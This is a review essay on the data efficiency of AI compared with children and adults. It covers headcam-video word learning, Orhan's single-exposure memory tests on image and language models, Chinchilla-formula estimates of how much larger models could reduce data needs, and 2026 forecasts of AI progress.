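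Larger collections show how rarely speech describes what the camera records. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView's headcam video, and both scored near chance on a test of words and grammar. The same kinds of model approached CLIP's performance when trained on a similar amount of captioned pictures. Lin and colleagues' test included rare words and eight grammatical constructions, while Vong and Lake tested common nouns, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), another attempt to train a model on infant-like data, reports some generalisation beyond the training material, but far less than infants manage.

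*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, using 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. The best model scored 81.6 percent on new photographs of 60 common objects, but its vision network had trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose vision networks trained only on BabyView scored far lower. Those networks could still sort the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning names from cluttered home video.

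An AI model classified only about 10 percent of the utterances as referring to something visible, and a check against human ratings put the true share nearer 16 percent. Training on only the utterances the model selected raised the best score to 88.8 percent. Training on video from many children worked no better than training on the same amount from a few. This is slight evidence that diversity does not explain HVM-1's results, though word learning is a different task.

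The models also improved on a different schedule from children. Frank and colleagues assume children are awake about 4,000 hours a year, so a one-year-old has had more experience than the 2,441 hours of data the models learned from, yet knows few of the test words. Children then learn very quickly during their second year, while the models' scores rise much more gradually as data is added. The comparison is approximate because the models went through their data repeatedly and in random order, but it is evidence that this kind of model does not fully explain how children learn words.

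Frank and colleagues conclude that learning names by association works only for a learner that already sees well. Children could acquire that ability from experience or partly inherit it, so the result shifts the question of innate bias from word learning back to vision. The whole BabyView release they used contains 2,701 hours of video, less visual experience than a child gets in the first year, so the result does not show that experience is insufficient.

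## Memory after one exposure, and forecasts of data-efficient AI

The networks trained on children's recordings saw the same video many times, as a child does not. Orhan has tested how much a network remembers after a single exposure. The networks he tested did badly with pictures in 2022 and very well with sentences in 2023.

### Pictures

People are very good at remembering pictures. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures once each, and a few days later they could recognise them with high accuracy. Brady and colleagues found in 2008 that such memories are also detailed. Their subjects looked at 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, in a session that took more than five hours. They then saw 300 pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and had to pick the old one. In a hundred pairs, the new picture showed a kind of object that had not appeared before.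 In another hundred it showed a different example of the same kind of object as the old one, and in the rest it showed the same object in a different state, such as a box open instead of closed.

In *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory*, Orhan (2022) ran the same experiment on Image GPT, a network that predicts a picture one pixel at a time and so assigns a probability to any picture. Orhan shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, trained the network on all 2,500, and counted the picture with the higher probability in each pair as the network's answer. A large enough network can learn 2,500 pictures perfectly with enough passes, so the fair comparison with people is its score after one pass.

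After one exposure, a 77-million-parameter network pretrained on ImageNet got 53 percent of the pairs right. Guessing gives 50 percent, and people score close to 90. Networks pretrained on ImageNet or SAYCam needed about 10 passes to match people, and networks with no earlier training needed dozens.

The networks also made different mistakes from people. After ten passes, the SAYCam network scored about 96 percent when both pictures showed the same kind of object but only 82.5 percent when the new one showed a different kind, the easiest case for people. Orhan did not know why. The scoring may be responsible, because a plain picture tends to get a higher probability than a cluttered one regardless of training, so a plain new picture can beat a cluttered familiar one. Two pictures of the same kind of object differ less in this way. If so, the test understates what the networks remembered,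 and comparing how much each picture's probability changed during training would be fairer.

Orhan doubted that scale would fix the problem. Networks pretrained on 1, 10 or 100 percent of SAYCam did about equally well, and pretraining on ImageNet instead made no clear difference. After one pass, the larger network scored 53.2 percent and one a quarter of its size scored 51.4. If every quadrupling in size adds 2 points, matching people would take about 18 quadruplings, or 10¹⁹ parameters, roughly 10,000 times the number of connections in a human brain.

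The evidence about earlier training data is better than the evidence about size. The scores for the two sizes differ by 1.8 points, but each has a standard error of about 2.5, so the true effect of size could be zero or several times larger than measured. Orhan calculated that a gain of 4 points per quadrupling of size would cut the number of parameters required by a factor of a million, to 10¹³. He also acknowledged that much larger networks might improve suddenly.

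The paper recommends better algorithms instead. One option is to add a separate store that keeps compressed copies of what the network has seen. Some neuroscientists think the brain does something similar, with one system that learns quickly and another that learns slowly.

### Sentences

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) tested 19 language models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. He based the design on a 1967 experiment on human memory by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Orhan collected sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' training data, trained each model on 600 of them, and paired each of the 600 with a new sentence. The sentence the model predicted more accurately was taken as its answer to which of the two it had seen.

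After one exposure, nearly all the models were very accurate, and all of them easily beat Shepard's subjects. They still did very well when the new sentence paraphrased the old one or differed from it by a single word, such as "duty" for "obligation". The models had therefore stored something close to the exact wording, not only the gist.

Reciting the sentences was harder. When Orhan gave the models the first half of a sentence and had them complete it, their answers were far from perfect after one exposure, but most models were nearly perfect after three.

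Most of these memories did not last, however. Orhan took a model with 6 billion parameters, already trained on the sentences three times, and continued training it on news articles. Its ability to complete the original sentences fell sharply within about ten training updates, then declined more slowly. It could still complete a few sentences after 100,000 updates, and recognition declined much less than recall. Human memory follows a similar curve, in which people forget rapidly at first but can retain some memories for decades. Orhan concluded that the main challenge for language models is retaining information rather than learning it.

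Fast learning did not depend on a huge amount of earlier training. Orhan also trained a version of the 6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 143 million tokens, 0.04 percent as many as the original, and it remembered sentences about as well as the original did. This smaller training set is close in size to the 100 million tokens from which Orhan says people acquire language.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

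These experiments don't establish that networks remember sentences better than pictures, because too many other things differed between them. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since even language models with 125 million parameters did well. But Orhan tried many learning rates and batch sizes for the language models, in about 20,000 runs, and reported the settings that gave the best memory. The picture experiments used only one learning rate and one batch size, so some of the difference could come from tuning.

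There were also four times as many pictures as sentences, which gives later items more chances to overwrite earlier ones. Human recognition memory is especially strong for visual material, so matching people on pictures is harder. It also isn't clear that looking at a picture for three seconds, perhaps moving the eyes several times, is equivalent to one pass through a network.

Remembering an example is also different from learning from it, since a network could memorise every sentence it is trained on without learning any grammar. But the memory results matter for AI that learns on the job, which would have to remember a correction a month after receiving it once. In these experiments the language models could memorise something after one exposure but mostly could not retain it.

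Orhan's view of scaling depends on the task. The 2022 memory paper suggests that more data and larger models may not be enough, while the 2023 paper suggests that they may be enough for object recognition. These papers extrapolate performance on particular tasks and do not forecast AI progress. Others have based forecasts on the data gap, and in 2026 they disagreed about how much of the gap larger models could close.

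### How much data a larger model could save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (also known as *The sample efficiency black hole*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than current models and that making the models larger cannot close the gap. He is responding to the popular argument that brains are much bigger than today's networks and that bigger networks need less data.

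Patel relies on a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

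The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. The best way to divide a fixed budget is to balance the two, so that 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more data. This happens when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

which makes the parameter term b/a, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

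(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about 10. The exact constants make little difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and its corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different text dataset and found 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives 7.1. For unlimited parameters to cut the data needed a thousandfold, both exponents would have to be about 0.1.

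The starting point matters more. Patel assumes a model whose training compute is split optimally between network size and data, but developers often train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. Enlarging the network would help these models more.

| Starting model | Change in parameters | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best split of the budget, original exponents | Unlimited | 8.5-fold |
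| Best split of the budget, corrected exponents | Unlimited | 7.1-fold |
| Best split of the budget, corrected exponents | 15 times as many | 3.9-fold |
| 70 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens, corrected fit | Unlimited | about 60-fold |

Even a 60-fold saving is small compared with the roughly 120,000-fold gap in words between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a twenty-year-old who hears a lot of speech. So if the formula holds, Patel is right that size alone is not enough.

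There are good reasons to doubt that the formula holds this far out. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger ones got worse as the difference in compute grew. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the fit survives sizeable errors in the parameter counts, but they tested it on the original data, not on extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because they found that the formula fits badly when a model has very little data for its size. A brain with 150 trillion connections and 200 million words is far more extreme, with one word for every 750,000 connections. The five omitted models did unusually badly, though, so they give no reason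 to expect a larger saving.

The formula also limits the saving because it adds a term for data to a term for size, so a bigger network cannot make each token more useful. Orhan's 2023 formula for images multiplies the terms instead, which means that a large enough network could make up for almost any shortage of video. Patel's result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how size and data combine. Neither formula is enough to show how they combine in the other's domain, because one predicts loss on text and the other accuracy on pictures. Training networks of very different sizes on the same small amounts of text would test Patel's assumption directly.

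The calculation covers only one kind of model, trained on each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods with higher exponents.

### Whether the comparison is fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders or monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, because much of their speed had come from what they already knew.

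The post also points to systems that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration, it scored 100, while people score about 70,000. Such methods need less real experience because they use more computing to practise on imagined experience. Nobody has yet made them work as broadly as language models do.

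The post also attributes part of the data gap to brain size. It estimates that the brain has about 15 times as many connections as one of the largest current models has parameters. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that difference would reduce the data needed only about fourfold, so prior knowledge, sensory experience and better training methods have to account for most of the gap. The post doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

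Patel accepts that evolution helped, but argues that the human genome is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a trained model. Evolution may instead have supplied good learning rules and goals. Patel also points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else despite receiving much less sensory data, which is a serious objection to the sensory explanation.

On the driving example, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that thirty hours of lessons should not be compared with everything a self-driving system has learned from. But he pointed out that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The post's author replied that there was a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two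 years of varied driving. Two years is still far more than thirty hours, and the lack of any working example favours Byrnes.

Patel's best evidence concerns learning after the initial training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while developers pay large numbers of experts to write examples for each new skill they want a model to learn. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, a model may try one problem hundreds or thousands of times. Earlier experience cannot explain this difference so easily, because the model has already had plenty of it. The post's reply is that models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in their prompt. This is fast learning, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model loses what it learned once the example leaves the prompt. Orhan's retention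 results suggest that training the model on the example would not be enough to make it remember.

### Whether AI needs to learn from little data

Poor sample efficiency need not prevent AI from doing a job. Patel argues that developers can afford very wasteful training because they pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. According to the LessWrong post, automation could also proceed quickly even if models always needed a hundred times as much data as people. Automation makes commercial sense if collecting the data, training the model and running it cost less than the wages it replaces.

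Mathematics gives some support to this view. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. Two months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had discussed another result found with AI in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. That result was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. These systems did not need to learn mathematics from as few examples as a student does. A computer can check many proofs automatically, so a model can practise on far more problems than a person could attempt in a lifetime.

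Other work offers fewer chances to practise. In a 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed why real-world tasks are hard to turn into this kind of training. A robot has to wait for objects to move, and a business decision may take years to prove right or wrong. Orhan made the related point in 2022 that a network cannot always take another pass through its data, because some data arrives in a continuous stream and may not be stored.

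In June Patel left open whether AI that learns inefficiently could still do the research needed to fix that inefficiency. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

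The new forecast is compatible with the June argument about scaling. Models could remain far less sample efficient than people and still discover better learning algorithms, as long as they can run and check enough experiments quickly. Small training runs suit this fairly well. Testing whether a new algorithm still works at the largest scale is slower and more expensive, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about that part of AI research.
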